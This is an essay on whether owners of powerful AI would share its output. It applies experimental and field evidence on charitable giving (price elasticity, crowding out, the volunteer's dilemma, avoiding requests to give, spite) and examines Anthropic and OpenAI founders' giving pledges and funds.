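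Recipients gain in every row, but they may not gain enough. Suppose an owner receives $100 billion a year, gives 10% of it at full price, and treats the rest of humanity as a single recipient. If each dollar's worth of help cost a tenth of a cent, an owner with an elasticity of 0.5 would provide each of the world's 8.2 billion people with $43 worth of help a year. That would rise to about $1,200 with an elasticity of 1 and about $9,500 with an elasticity of 1.5, nearly enough for a floor of $10,000. We can't tell from any experiment so far which of these owners we would get.

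A perfectly selfish owner gives nothing at any price, but is hard to tell from one who cares a tiny bit about others. Suppose someone whose elasticity is 2 would give away one cent out of $100 at full price. If giving a dollar cost 10 cents, they would still spend only 10 cents, and most researchers would call them selfish. If it cost a tenth of a cent, they would spend $9, and the recipient would get about $9,000. The hope that slight generosity will be enough depends heavily on people like this, and we don't know how many there are.

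### Needs that fill up and costs that stay

The formula assumes the elasticity is the same at every price, but there are several reasons to think it would change when help becomes extremely cheap.

One is that people eventually have what they need. At a tenth of a cent per dollar's worth of help, a $10,000 floor for everyone would cost $82 billion a year. If the price fell tenfold again, it would cost $8.2 billion. An owner who wanted to provide only the floor would spend less each time the price fell, and recipients would still get the same amount. That does them no harm as long as the owner has a generous idea of what people need, but an owner who thinks food and a bed are enough will stop there, however cheap schools and hospitals become.

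Helping also has costs that don't fall just because machines produce more. Suppose feeding a town costs an owner $1 million for food and $10,000 for everything else, such as deciding whom to feed, checking that the food arrives and dealing with the local government. If food becomes a thousand times cheaper, the food bill drops to $1,000, but the other $10,000 stays. The total falls from $1,010,000 to $11,000, so helping becomes only about 92 times cheaper. If food then became free, the owner would save only another $1,000.

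Some British taxpayers already don't claim deductions on their gifts because of the bother. Bother matters little when a gift is large, but it could stop an owner from making a gift that would cost them only a few pounds.

AI could do most of this work. Machines that can run an economy can presumably run a food programme, so administration may get as cheap as the food. The owner's attention is harder to replace. Giving the order might take only a sentence, but the owner still has to think of helping or listen to someone who suggests it.

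Helping also carries risks that remain when supplies become plentiful. Food can end up with a hostile army, and an owner who has fed a town for years may be blamed if deliveries stop. A cautious owner might decide that doing nothing is safer, even when helping is almost free.

### Wants without a limit

A giver's choices also depend on what else the money can buy. In today's experiments, people who keep $10 can spend it on lunch. Even billionaires tend to enjoy a tenth house less than the first, which should make it easier for them to give money away. But powerful AI might give its owners new things to want, including some they can never get enough of.

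Longer life is the clearest example. If machines could keep a person alive, or run a copy of their mind, for as long as the energy lasted, twice the resources would buy twice as many years. Suppose an owner's fortune would pay for a billion years of life. Covering a floor that costs 0.64% of it would use up 6.4 million of those years. An owner who counts the loss in years may not consider it small, even though it is a tiny percentage of the fortune.

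I doubt many people would care about the last few million years of a billion, though, when most of us hardly plan for the next decade. The same goes for property in space. Someone who owned a whole planet could live only slightly more comfortably than someone who owned half of one.

An owner who wants to run as much computing as possible, or to fill galaxies with a particular kind of life, is harder to satisfy because the project has a use for every star. In the formula, such an owner would put less weight on other people than the same person does today, because keeping the money has become more attractive. Experiments with today's shopping choices can't predict that change.

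Power is another thing that machines can't make more of. Someone who holds all the votes in a company and gives away a tenth keeps nine tenths, whether the company is worth a million dollars or a trillion. One person can gain control over what the machines do only if someone else loses it, so the price of control doesn't fall as output grows.

An owner can easily give away food without losing control, but not land, computing power or shares in the machines, because recipients can use these to refuse the owner's wishes or compete with the owner. Some postwar founders gave company shares to their family foundations but kept the votes. An owner of powerful AI could similarly give away plenty of food and medicine but share almost none of the wealth that produces them.

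### Voting when it costs almost nothing

Cheap gifts involve little sacrifice, so they may bring the giver less warm glow and less credit. If so, people might want to help less as helping gets cheaper. Elections offer some evidence on this, because voting for the right thing can require almost no personal sacrifice.

Suppose a ballot measure would cost a voter $500 and bring other people $5,000. If the vote has one chance in ten of deciding the result, supporting the measure costs the voter $50 on average. If it has one chance in 100,000, the average cost is half a cent. *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) argues that voters also get satisfaction from doing what they believe is ethical, and that this matters more, relative to self-interest, as the chance of deciding the result shrinks. Large elections should therefore favour the option that voters consider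 morally better. A second reason to expect this is that the people who still vote are increasingly those who get the most satisfaction from voting ethically. The results of an experiment by Feddersen and colleagues were consistent with their theory.

This counts against the idea that doing good must hurt to feel good. But the voter's help shrinks along with the cost, so the price of giving stays the same. At one chance in ten, the vote is worth an average of $500 to other people, and at one in 100,000 it is worth five cents. In both cases, each dollar of expected help costs the voter 10 cents.

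An owner who could feed a city for half a cent would be in a better position than the voter, because the city would actually get the food. Anyone willing to vote ethically at that cost should also be willing to feed the city. But an owner who only wants to feel ethical can instead make a gesture that achieves nothing, such as praising a plan that nobody will carry out.

The point about voter turnout is less encouraging. In an election, people who don't care can stay at home and leave the decision to those who do. But if the machines have only one owner, and that owner doesn't care, nobody else can make the decision.

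### When the sums get larger

Owners of powerful AI would also divide far more money than anyone in a laboratory. The formula assumes that richer people give the same share, and experiments with larger sums are a limited test of that.

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 21 papers, with 3,233 participants, in which researchers varied how much real money people had to divide. In the dictator game, people gave a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, or about a seventh of the typical distance between one person's gift and the average. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, the size of the sum made almost no difference. An owner of powerful AI would be closer to the dictator, since people who refuse the owner's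 help can't take away the owner's fortune by doing so.

The sums in most of these dictator games were still small. The median large sum was only $20, and the median study compared sums that differed by a factor of 4.5. Larney and colleagues found signs that the effect grows as the gap widens, and fitted a line to the 18 dictator results:

effect = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(larger sum ÷ smaller sum)

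For a hundredfold difference, this gives 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. For a thousandfold difference, it gives 0.68, but none of the dictator studies went beyond a hundredfold, so the second figure is another extrapolation. With so few results, the slope itself could also be partly due to chance.

In one of the hundredfold comparisons, run in Bangladesh, Leibbrandt and colleagues raised the sum from about a day's wages to about a hundred days'. When people were asked to give, they gave a much smaller share of the larger sum. When the researchers described the same kind of choice as taking money from the other person, the size of the sum made no clear difference. Each version had only 45 participants, but how an owner thinks about the money may matter as much as the amount. An owner who sees the machines' output as partly everyone's might share more of it than one who sees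 it as a private fortune.

*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021) reports an experiment with larger prizes. Over 500 people decided what share of a €5, €100 or €1,000 lottery prize to donate before they knew whether they had won. As the prize rose, people promised more euros but a smaller share. They still promised about 20% of €1,000, roughly a month's pay for people their age. About as many people offered half of the €1,000 as of the smaller prizes, but nobody offered all of it. Promising part of a prize you may never win is easier than handing over money you already have, so gifts of that second kind might have fallen further.

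People may also feel that good behaviour has earned them the right to keep more. *High stakes* describes an online experiment in which researchers gave people a chance to cheat and raised the possible gain by up to 500 times. Those who resisted cheating when the stakes were high then donated a smaller fraction of their earnings to charity. An owner who had turned down a chance to abuse powerful AI might likewise feel they had already done their share.

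People were most generous in the study with the largest sum. Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity. The half who had to share their spending decisions on Twitter were about as generous as the half who had to keep them private.

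The $6,400 is less selfless than it sounds because, according to Big Think, it included things people enjoyed themselves, such as shared dinners and holidays. The donations are closer to what economists usually mean by giving. They made up about 17% of the money, well below the 28% that Larney and colleagues cite as the average in dictator games. People who posted about their spending donated 23% and the others donated 15%, but the difference could be due to chance. One woman gave away the whole $10,000 in twenty grants of $500 to people in her community, so people sometimes give everything even when the sum is large.

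The same $10,000 added about 10% to the incomes of participants in the four rich countries and about 125% in Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya. The two groups spent similar shares of it on other people, though those in rich countries donated more to charity. The larger donations fit the idea that giving is easier for people who will hardly miss the money, but people in poorer countries may have had more relatives and neighbours who needed their help directly.

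Participants had volunteered through the social media channels of TED, which runs conferences and publishes talks, so they may have been unusually public-spirited. They also had to spend all the money within three months and couldn't save or invest it. Someone who can't keep $10,000 soon runs out of things to buy for themselves and becomes more willing to spend it on others, for example on dinner for friends. An owner of powerful AI would have no such deadline and could put everything they didn't give away into more machines.

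## If others are already helping, does each owner give less?

An owner of powerful AI who hears that another owner or a government is already feeding the hungry may see little point in helping too. Economists call it *crowding out* when one party gives less because another gives. Most of the experiments described so far had a single giver, so they can't show how much crowding out to expect among several owners.

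### Two owners and a tax

Suppose two owners have $90 each. Both are pure altruists, so they don't mind who pays. If each puts equal weight on what they keep for themselves and what the recipients get in total, each gives $30 and keeps $60, and the recipients get $60.

Now a government taxes each owner $10 and gives the $20 to the recipients. Each owner responds by giving $10 less, which restores the old outcome. The recipients still get $60, but $20 of it now comes from the state. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, showed that this holds generally for such donors. They cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the state moves, until they give nothing. In the example, that happens at a tax of $30 each. Taxes above that level do increase what the recipients get, and a tax of $40 each gets them $80.

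Moving money between the owners makes no difference either. If one has $70 and the other $110, they give $10 and $50, which is still $60. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) gives a short proof. What each owner keeps depends only on the total help they want to see, so adding up everyone's budgets shows that this total depends only on their combined wealth. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised this *neutrality result* in 1986. It holds only if the money moves among people who give and who carry on giving afterwards, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. If one owner has $50 and the other $130, the poorer one stops giving and the recipients get $65.

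Outside money also helps the recipients somewhat. If a foreigner gives them $20, each owner gives about $6.70 less, and the recipients end up about $6.70 better off.

By the same reasoning, anyone relying on slight generosity can expect little more from many owners than from one. Suppose an owner with $100 puts 1% of the weight on other people. Alone, that owner gives $1. Ten such owners give about ten cents each, or $1.01 in total. If help becomes a thousand times cheaper, the $1.01 buys a thousand times as much, but the ten owners still spend no more.

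### How warm glow weakens the result

Owners who enjoy giving cut back less, because paying tax doesn't feel like making a gift. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use this formula for a giver's satisfaction:

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

As in Andreoni's model, x is what the giver keeps, G is the total help, and g is the giver's own gift. The weight α measures concern for the recipients, and β measures warm glow. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

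The table shows three pairs of owners with $90 each, with weights that make everyone give $30 before the tax.

| What the owners care about | Each gives after a $10 tax | Recipients get, with the $20 from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients only (α = 0.5, β = 0) | $20 | $60 |
| Both (α = 0.35, β = 0.1) | $23 | $66 |
| Warm glow only (α = 0, β = 0.33) | $27 | $73 |

When the state gives $20, the middle pair together give $14 less, so crowding out is 70%. Even the last pair give a little less, because the tax leaves them poorer.

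Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this on 85 students in Pittsburgh. Each student could give money towards books for a child whose home had just burned. A foundation also gave a fixed sum, and nobody else was buying the child books. In one comparison, the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 while the student's own money fell from $46 to $40, as if a tax had paid for the increase. Students cut their gifts by 97 cents for each extra dollar the foundation gave. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34 instead, students cut theirs by 82 cents per extra dollar.

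Another book matters less to a child who already has several, but giving it may feel just as good. This good feeling, called warm glow, therefore becomes a larger part of the reason to give as others give more, so crowding out should shrink. The evidence that it does is not strong, since a difference this large would appear about 7% of the time by chance. If the difference is real, people cut back most in response to others' giving while the recipients are still badly off.

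Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated that 37 of the students were pure altruists, 33 had mixed motives and only eight cared about warm glow alone. That is less warm glow than Crumpler and Grossman's experiment suggested, perhaps because every dollar in this study bought something for a particular child.

Wording also affects how much people give. In *Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Payne describe an experiment in which either a student started with $18 and a charity with $2, or the student started with $15 and the charity with $5. When the experimenters presented these amounts only as starting balances, the charity's extra $3 had no effect on gifts. When they told students that the charity's money was a tax on their own $20, gifts fell by the full $3. An owner who thinks of a tax bill as help for the poor may therefore give less than one who thinks of it as a cost of doing business.

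### Churches, charities and government money

Crowding out is much harder to find outside the laboratory. De Wit and Bekkers (2017) pooled earlier estimates in *Government support and charitable donations*. An extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less private giving in experiments, but six cents more in other data.

Some of that difference is probably misleading. An earthquake makes both governments and private donors give more, which can hide crowding out. But donors may also not know what the government is doing, whereas people in a laboratory are told. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a study of American states that use lottery revenue to pay for education. The lottery money reduced private donations to education by 8%, partly because some states advertised what it was for.

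The New Deal, the American relief programme of the 1930s, is a better test because it was so large. In 1926 American congregations spent over $150 million on things other than their own upkeep, while state and local governments spent about $60 million on charity. Gruber and Hungerman (2005), in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, followed six large denominations, state by state, from 1929 to 1939. Because a state's hard times could have affected both its relief money and its churches, they used the relief money that states received because their congressmen had served longer on the committee that controls spending.

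Each dollar of government relief reduced church charity by about three cents. That sounds trivial, but church charity had been only about a tenth the size of the New Deal, so it fell by about 30%. Both figures are right. The government displaced a large part of what churches gave, and the poor still came out far ahead. (The church figures include foreign missions, so they are only a rough guide to what happened to local relief.)

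When a charity receives a government grant, private donations sometimes fall because the charity does less fundraising, not because donors choose to give less. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used tax returns from more than 8,000 American charities to estimate that a $1,000 grant reduced private donations by $727. The charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which reduced donations by $772. If fundraising had not changed, donors would have given $45 more, perhaps because a grant suggests that a charity is good. In other versions of the analysis, donors' own decisions accounted for up to 30% of the fall.

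British results were more encouraging. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* reports on more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, and small charities seemed to attract extra money from other sources.

AI owners would probably behave more like foundations, which keep track of what others fund, than like ordinary donors, because there would be few of them and each would know whom the others were helping. In Canada, Andreoni and Payne found that after a charity won a grant, people who gave to it directly gave more, while foundations and other charities gave less. And if public money led charities to stop asking for donations, some owners might stop thinking about giving at all.

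### When one helper is enough

Feeding everyone might become so cheap that one owner could easily do it alone. The owners then wouldn't need to share the cost, but one of them would still have to act. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this problem the *volunteer's dilemma*.

There are n owners, and each decides whether to help without knowing what the others will do. Helping costs an owner c. If at least one owner helps, every owner gets a benefit v, which is bigger than c, from seeing people fed. So each owner would help if nobody else was going to, but would rather somebody else did it.

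Suppose each owner holds back with probability q. An owner who helps is sure of v − c. An owner who holds back gets v unless all the others hold back too, which has probability q^(n−1). If one choice were better, everyone would make it, so in a balance where all the owners behave alike the two must be equally good:

v − c = v × (1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody helps if all n hold back, and the probability of that is q^n, or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

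| Cost of helping, as a share of its benefit to one owner | Chance that each of 10 owners holds back | Chance that nobody helps, 2 owners | Chance that nobody helps, 10 owners | Chance that nobody helps, 100 owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 1% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| 0.001 | 46% | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

At the lower cost, somebody almost always helps, even though each of the ten owners still holds back nearly half the time. Lowering the cost can therefore overcome the effects of free-riding. Adding owners makes it slightly more likely that nobody helps, while a single owner who values the result more than the cost of helping would always help.

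The big assumption is that every owner values people being fed. An owner who doesn't care whether people eat has a v of zero and won't help at any price above zero, so adding more such owners doesn't make help more likely.

In the model, everyone also chooses only once, without knowing what the others will choose. Real owners could notice that nobody had fed a town and step in the next day, or agree to take turns. They could also each wait for another to go first while people went hungry.

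One helper also has to be enough. That is plausible for a cheap fixed floor but not for help beyond it, because every extra dollar there does some extra good. Beyond the floor, the owners face the problem of the two altruists again. Ten slightly generous owners might reliably provide the floor and then add very little.

### Taxes or gifts?

Taxing AI owners to support everyone else might well end many of their gifts. But the lost gifts can't exceed what the owners would have given. If they would have given 1% of their income and a government takes 10% for transfers, at least nine tenths of the transfer is new help.

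The promise of gifts is also not a good reason to leave owners untaxed. A pure altruist who would have given the money anyway loses nothing when the state takes it and passes it on. An owner who objects must want something more, such as the pleasure of giving or control over where the money goes, or doubt that the state will spend it well, which can be a fair objection.

Altruistic owners might even want the tax. Each of the two owners with $90 would like the other to give more, but neither can make that happen by giving. They care equally about what they keep and what the recipients get, so their satisfaction rises with the product of the two amounts. Without a tax, each owner keeps $60 and the recipients get $60, for a product of 3,600. A tax of $45 each leaves each owner with $45 and gets the recipients $90, for a product of 4,050. Both owners prefer this, though neither would choose to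 give $45 if the other was also giving.

If a government held back because it expected gifts that didn't come, private donors might fill only part of the gap. Gruber and Hungerman cite a study of one Christian denomination after the United States cut welfare for immigrants in the 1990s. The denomination's churches spent 20 to 38 cents more for each dollar the government cut.

A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour might stop sharing tax revenue with them. Trammell and Ho point out that people who owned voting shares in AI companies would receive dividends without depending on the state to pass them on.

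### Does one gift lead to another?

One owner's gift could also encourage the others to give, as news of the €60,000 gift did at the Munich opera. *Charitable Giving* and NBER's summary offer several reasons why early gifts encourage later ones, but not all of them would apply to AI owners.

Some projects, such as a new hospital wing, are useless half-built, so donors hesitate to give first. Fundraisers often collect about 30% of the money from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. An owner who could pay for the whole project wouldn't need that reassurance. An endorsement like the one at the opera would also matter less for food aid, since everyone knows that hungry people need food.

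A third reason looks more promising: people judge how much they should give partly by what others give. Callers to a public radio station gave more when the station told them about a large recent donation. Owners who compare themselves with one another might also give more, since an owner who gave 1% could look stingy beside one who gave 10%.

Rival owners could also bargain, each agreeing to match the other's gifts. Faias and colleagues cite a result by Varian that two givers can both be better off if each subsidises the other's gifts.

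Both methods work only if there is something left to pay for. If the first owner has already fed the town, the second can truthfully say that the town doesn't need more food. Whether the second owner then pays for a school or keeps the money may depend on whether anybody asks for a school.

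## How many owners have to be generous?

Some owners would feed a town even at great expense, others would do it only if it cost almost nothing, and some would refuse even then. An owner's *threshold* is the most they would pay to help.

As helping gets cheaper, the price drops below more owners' thresholds and more of them help. Better machines can bring the price close to zero but not below it. An owner who doesn't care about other people at all has a threshold of zero, so a lower price gives them no reason to help. An owner who dislikes seeing others do well has a negative threshold and would have to be paid to help. American tax law once did this for some company founders, who came out 16 cents ahead on each dollar they donated.

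Here are two imaginary groups of ten owners. In group A, eight owners have thresholds of $2, $1, 50 cents, 20 cents, 5 cents, 1 cent, a tenth of a cent and a hundredth of a cent, and the other two have thresholds at or below zero. Group B has the same top three thresholds, but the other seven are at or below zero.

| Price of a dollar's worth of help | Owners who help, group A | Owners who help, group B |
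|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 cents | 3 | 3 |
| 10 cents | 4 | 3 |
| 1 cent | 6 | 3 |
| A hundredth of a cent | 8 | 3 |

A researcher who halved the price from a dollar would see no difference between the groups. The effect of a thousandfold fall in price depends on how many people have thresholds between zero and a few cents, and experiments have hardly tested prices that low.

This model suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to guarantee everyone a fixed minimum. But in the formula for dividing money, anyone who puts any weight on other people gives at least a little at every price.

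### What an average leaves out

*Individual-level Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Kariv, List and colleagues, 2023) measured how each of 1,009 Americans responded to the price of giving. Each person picked a charity, then made 50 decisions about sharing money with it at varying prices.

The average elasticity of the amount received was −1.22, but the median was −0.76. If the price of giving halved, a donor with the average elasticity would spend about 16% more, while one with the median elasticity would spend about 15% less. A minority of very responsive people made the average response stronger, while a quarter of the group responded so weakly that they would spend at least 38% less. The pattern was the same among people with incomes of $75,000 or more, whose average was −1.49 and median −0.80.

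Elasticities can't describe people who never give, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. Some of the students who kept everything in dictator games may have thresholds of one cent and others of zero, but both groups would behave the same way at the prices in those games.

### People who would rather not know

Other people would help if they had to face the choice, but they avoid facing it. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Choosing B therefore cost the chooser 25 cents for each extra dollar the stranger received. When people knew both payoffs, 74% chose B.

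In another version, a coin flip had settled which option was better for the stranger. A still paid the chooser $6, but it paid the stranger either $1 or $5. People could click a button to find out which, at no cost, but about half didn't. When A was worse for the stranger, only 37% chose B.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with 54 students and made staying ignorant take as much effort as finding out. The share choosing B fell from 78% to 22%. The usual effect is smaller. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled results from 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

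People also avoid being asked. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston before Christmas. Some only rang the bell, while others also said "please give today". Asking raised donations by 69% with one bell ringer and by 45% with two. Yet when only one door had a bell ringer who asked, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door avoided it.

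The researchers had overlooked a third door around the corner, so they estimated how many people used it from the drop in traffic at the other two. They later counted shoppers on four days without bell ringers and found that traffic through the main doors was steady, which makes their estimate more believable.

Andreoni and colleagues argue that shoppers who avoided the bell ringer weren't callous, because a truly selfish person could walk past without guilt. If so, some owners who seem to have thresholds of zero would help when asked. Donations at the supermarket ranged from about 33 to 99 cents a minute, depending on how many bell ringers there were and whether they spoke, though the price of giving never changed. But an owner of powerful AI could avoid requests much more easily than a shopper, by telling the machines not to pass them on.

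### Paying to make others poorer

Negative thresholds are plausible because some people will spend money to make others worse off. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people into groups of four and let them win money by betting. Two people in each group also got extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then anonymously destroy other people's winnings, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed.

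62.5% of people destroyed others' money, even though they couldn't gain any by doing so, and the average person lost nearly half of their winnings. The share of people who destroyed money was about the same at every price, so a lower price didn't bring in more spiteful people, at least in this range. They did destroy less when it cost 25 pence.

Some of the destruction was probably defensive. One player who expected to be a target wrote, "So I fried them first". Destroying money was also the only thing players could do at that stage, so some may have done it out of curiosity.

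Most of the players who destroyed others' money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment targeted the richest players. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) found the same pattern in 80% of those who destroyed or redistributed money across three related experiments. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) reports that people will pay to raise others' incomes as well as to cut them, and that inequality strongly influences both. Owners of powerful AI would be among the richest, so any envy they felt would mostly be toward one another. But about 15% of the favoured players who destroyed money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment hit the poorer players at least as hard as the richer one.

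An owner who cares about rank can still feed everyone, because someone with a galaxy stays far ahead of people living on $10,000 a year. The danger is an owner who enjoys the gap itself, or the obedience of people who depend on them. That owner loses something whenever others become better off, even if the help costs nothing to produce.

### One generous owner among many

If some owners will never help, it matters how many owners there are. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being generous enough to provide the floor, and that one owner's character tells us nothing about another's. The chance that at least one of n owners is generous is

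1 − 0.95^n

The chance that at least one owner will help whatever the others do is 5% with one owner, 40% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Adding owners raises this chance because the owners differ. In the volunteer's dilemma, where they were all alike, adding owners made help slightly less likely.

The generous owner also has to be able to afford the $10,000 floor. Suppose the owners receive all of the world's output in equal shares. The floor would cost 0.64% of that output if output had grown a hundredfold, or 0.064% if it had grown a thousandfold.

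| Owners | Chance that at least one is generous | Share of one owner's income needed, output up 100 times | Share of one owner's income needed, output up 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.64% | 0.064% |
| 10 | 40% | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| 100 | 99% | 64% | 6.4% |

Someone willing to give up 0.64% of their income may refuse to give up 64%, so the 5% chance should shrink as the number of owners grows. But a hundred owners would include five generous ones on average, who could split the cost and pay about 13% of their income each.

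Generous people hold 5% of the world's output on average, however many owners there are. A single owner would mean they hold everything or nothing, while with thousands of owners they almost certainly hold about 5%, which is more than enough for a floor that costs 0.64%. But if a decent life came to cost half of all output, 5% would be too little, and a single owner would offer a better chance, at one in twenty.

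Owners may also think alike, since they could come from the same few companies and have the same friends and investors. If there is a 50% chance that they are either all generous or all not, the chance that at least one of a hundred owners is generous drops from 99% to 52%. For the same reason, a thousand copies of one AI system might count as only one owner.

Other owners may also be able to block the gift. An owner might stop a rival from feeding people on their land, fearing that those people would become loyal to the rival. Suppose 5% of owners are generous, 5% would block any gift, and the rest don't mind either way. In the extreme case where one objector can stop all help, the chance that help gets through is 5% with one owner, 25% with ten and 0.6% with a hundred. If objectors can only block deliveries on their own land, most people still get fed, but those living on objectors' land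 do not.

### MacKenzie Scott's share

The largest American gifts already depend on very few people. MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares she received in her divorce from its founder, Jeff Bezos, gave away about $7 billion in 2025. This was over a third of the $19.2 billion total for the very largest gifts (Lake, 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). Lake's figures for Scott, Michael Bloomberg, Bill Gates, Warren Buffett and the Dells add up to about $17 billion, roughly 90% of the total. If Scott had been less generous, few others would have been both rich and willing enough to make up the difference.

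American charities as a whole depend on her much less. They received $617 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), and Scott provided about 1% of it. Individuals gave $394 billion, much of it from people far less rich than she is. If a few owners held nearly all the wealth, those smaller donors would have little to give.

Bezos and Scott both got their fortunes from Amazon, but Bezos has given away a much smaller share of his. By *Forbes*'s 2025 count, Scott had given away about 40% of her net worth and Bezos about 1.7% (John, 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). Both could give Amazon shares under the same federal tax rules, so the price of giving probably explains little of the gap.

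Their habits may explain some of it. *Most billionaires are stuck in 'slow philanthropy'* (Lake, 2026) describes major donors who insist on approving every grant themselves. Scott lets charities decide how to spend the money, which makes giving much less work.

But one very generous owner isn't enough if somebody else has most of the money. Scott has nearly $35 billion left and Bezos has about $377 billion. Even $7 billion a year is about 2% of what economists think it would cost to end extreme poverty.

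### Do generous people win races?

Giving each owner a 5% chance of being generous assumes that generous people are as likely as anyone else to end up in control. In a race to build powerful AI, they could be at a disadvantage, because money given away can't buy computing power. Ruthless people might also take risks that others would refuse. But talented staff might prefer to work for someone they trust, and some people might enter the race because they want everyone to benefit.

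Suppose 5% of the people who enter the race are generous. If generous entrants are half as likely to win as the others, 2.6% of winners will be generous, and the chance that at least one of ten winners is generous is 23%. If they are twice as likely to win, those figures become 9.5% and 63%.

The giving record of today's rich points toward the lower figures. In a *Forbes* ranking that Graphic Online reprinted, 74% of the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 5% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reports that only 19 of the top 50 American donors of 2025 were among those 400.

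This is weak evidence about who wins. People who give away most of their money can drop off a list of the richest, so those who remain will look stingy even if generous people were just as good at getting rich. The list also includes heirs, who didn't have to compete for their wealth. None of these people has controlled machines that could feed everybody, so we don't know what they would do with them.

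The same sorting could continue among AI owners after the race. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes that grow at the same rate, and one gives away 5% of their wealth a year while the other gives nothing. After 50 years, the generous owner has only 8% as much as the other. Cheap help makes this less of a problem. If the generous owner could do enough good by giving away 0.64% a year, they would still have 73% as much as the other after 50 years.

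## What have the owners of AI companies promised and given?

Scott Alexander's joke about free moons relied on Dario Amodei's promise to give away 10% of his wealth. In the same month, January 2026, Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a price that makes their pledge worth $112 billion. A charitable foundation controls Anthropic's rival OpenAI and holds a stake in it worth more than that.

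Very little of this money has reached anybody yet. The table shows the status of the largest sums in early December 2026, with Anthropic's shares valued at the $83 they sold for in November.

| Giver | Promised | Already in a fund | Paid to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | nothing reported | nothing reported |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | more shares if the company grows | $70 billion | nothing reported |
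| Anthropic's staff, with the company's match | about $66 billion | amount not public | amount not public |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million in 2025, several hundred million dollars in 2026 |

### The founders' 80%

*Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that *Forbes* estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion when they made their pledge. The pledge was then worth about $21 billion. It has grown more than fivefold because it is a percentage of their wealth and the shares have risen. The founders could now give away the full 80% and keep an average of $4 billion each, slightly more than *Forbes*'s January estimate of their entire fortunes.

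Amodei wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the inequality AI may cause. He also suggested that companies might one day be able to keep paying employees long after their work stops being worth anything. That would be generous to people who already work at rich companies, but it wouldn't help anyone else.

Nothing forces the founders to keep their promise. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves open when the founders will give, how much and to whom. They also can't easily give yet because, like most founders after a share sale, they have to hold on to their shares for a time. Here that lasts up to a year, though they may be able to release some shares after about six months. So we can't tell from the lack of large gifts so far whether they mean to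 keep their promise.

The founders could also keep their promise without any charity receiving the money for years. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that gifts to private foundations and donor-advised funds would count toward the pledge. If all $112 billion went into foundations that paid out 5% a year, recipients would get $5.6 billion a year, about 2% of what economists think it would cost to end extreme poverty.

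Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their ordinary stock and still help control the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua explains that founders keep their say over how that share votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary stock they had at the sale. Some postwar founders kept control in a similar way, through their family foundations.

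A separate trust acts as a check on the founders because it can appoint most of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two contracts in the IPO filing that permanently give Amodei the votes of two charitable shareholders, so those charities get no power from the shares they already own.

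### A fund the company still owns

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund and committed 5% of its shares to it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations" as possible uses. It also mentions workers who lose out because of AI.

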